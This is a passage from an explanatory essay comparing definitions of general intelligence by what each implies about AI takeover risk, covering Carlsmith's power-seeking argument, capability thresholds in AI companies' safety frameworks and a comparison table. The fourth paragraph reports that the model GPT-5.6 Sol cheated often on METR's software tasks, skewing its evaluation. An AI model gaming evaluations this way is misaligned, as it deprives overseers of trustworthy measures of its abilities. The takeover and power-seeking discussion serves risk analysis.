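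A system could meet all three conditions and still be useless at music, cookery and most of chemistry. Those gaps might mean it isn't AGI, but they would be no reason to feel safer. A system that could answer any question at an expert's level but never made a plan would fail the second condition, however general it was. Even a system that met all three might not seek power, since that also depends on its goals. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith doesn't argue in enough detail that such abilities would let AI disempower humanity permanently. This objection is to a later step in the argument, which is easier to see when the word "general" is dropped.

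AI companies have made a similar change in their safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. The frameworks set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, so a company does not have to decide whether its model is AGI before adding protections. In 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution for its ChatGPT Agent in biology and chemistry.

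Some developers also set thresholds for AI that improves AI. According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind lists two in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, one for automating AI research and one for accelerating it, and reports that the model has reached neither. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement.

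Thresholds for particular abilities are easier to test than generality, but the tests can still fail. METR tried to estimate how long a software task takes a person when Sol's success rate on such tasks falls to half. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated, and a general system is more likely than a narrow one to have abilities that nobody thought to test.

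The definitions of general intelligence therefore differ in how much they reveal about the threat, and in how much comfort a gap in knowledge should give:

| Definition | What it implies about the threat | Comfort from a gap in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in many environments | A very high scorer would be good at gaining power if that served its goal, but no particular score marks the start of danger | Little, because the system may learn what it needs |
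| Yudkowsky: learning many domains and planning across them | The system has the planning that a takeover would require, though perhaps not the skill, speed or numbers | Little, unless something keeps the information out of reach |
| Chollet: learning new skills efficiently | The system could acquire dangerous skills quickly, but it might make no plans of its own | Very little, because gaps close fast |
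| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most valuable work | Many copies could earn money and do research, so numbers matter even if no copy is a genius | Some, if the system lacks a skill that it would need and can't learn |
| Morris and colleagues: matching skilled adults at most tasks | The danger depends on which tasks the system has mastered, which its level doesn't reveal | Some, on the same condition |
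| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult in ten abilities | One copy might be no more dangerous than one person, while a system that falls short of AGI could be worse | Little, because a low score in one ability can hide great skill in another |
| Müller and Cannon: intelligence that includes reflecting on goals | Reflection might lead the system to give up a harmful goal, but a system that never reflects could be dangerous without counting as general | None if the gap is in ethics, since ignorance of ethics restrains nothing |
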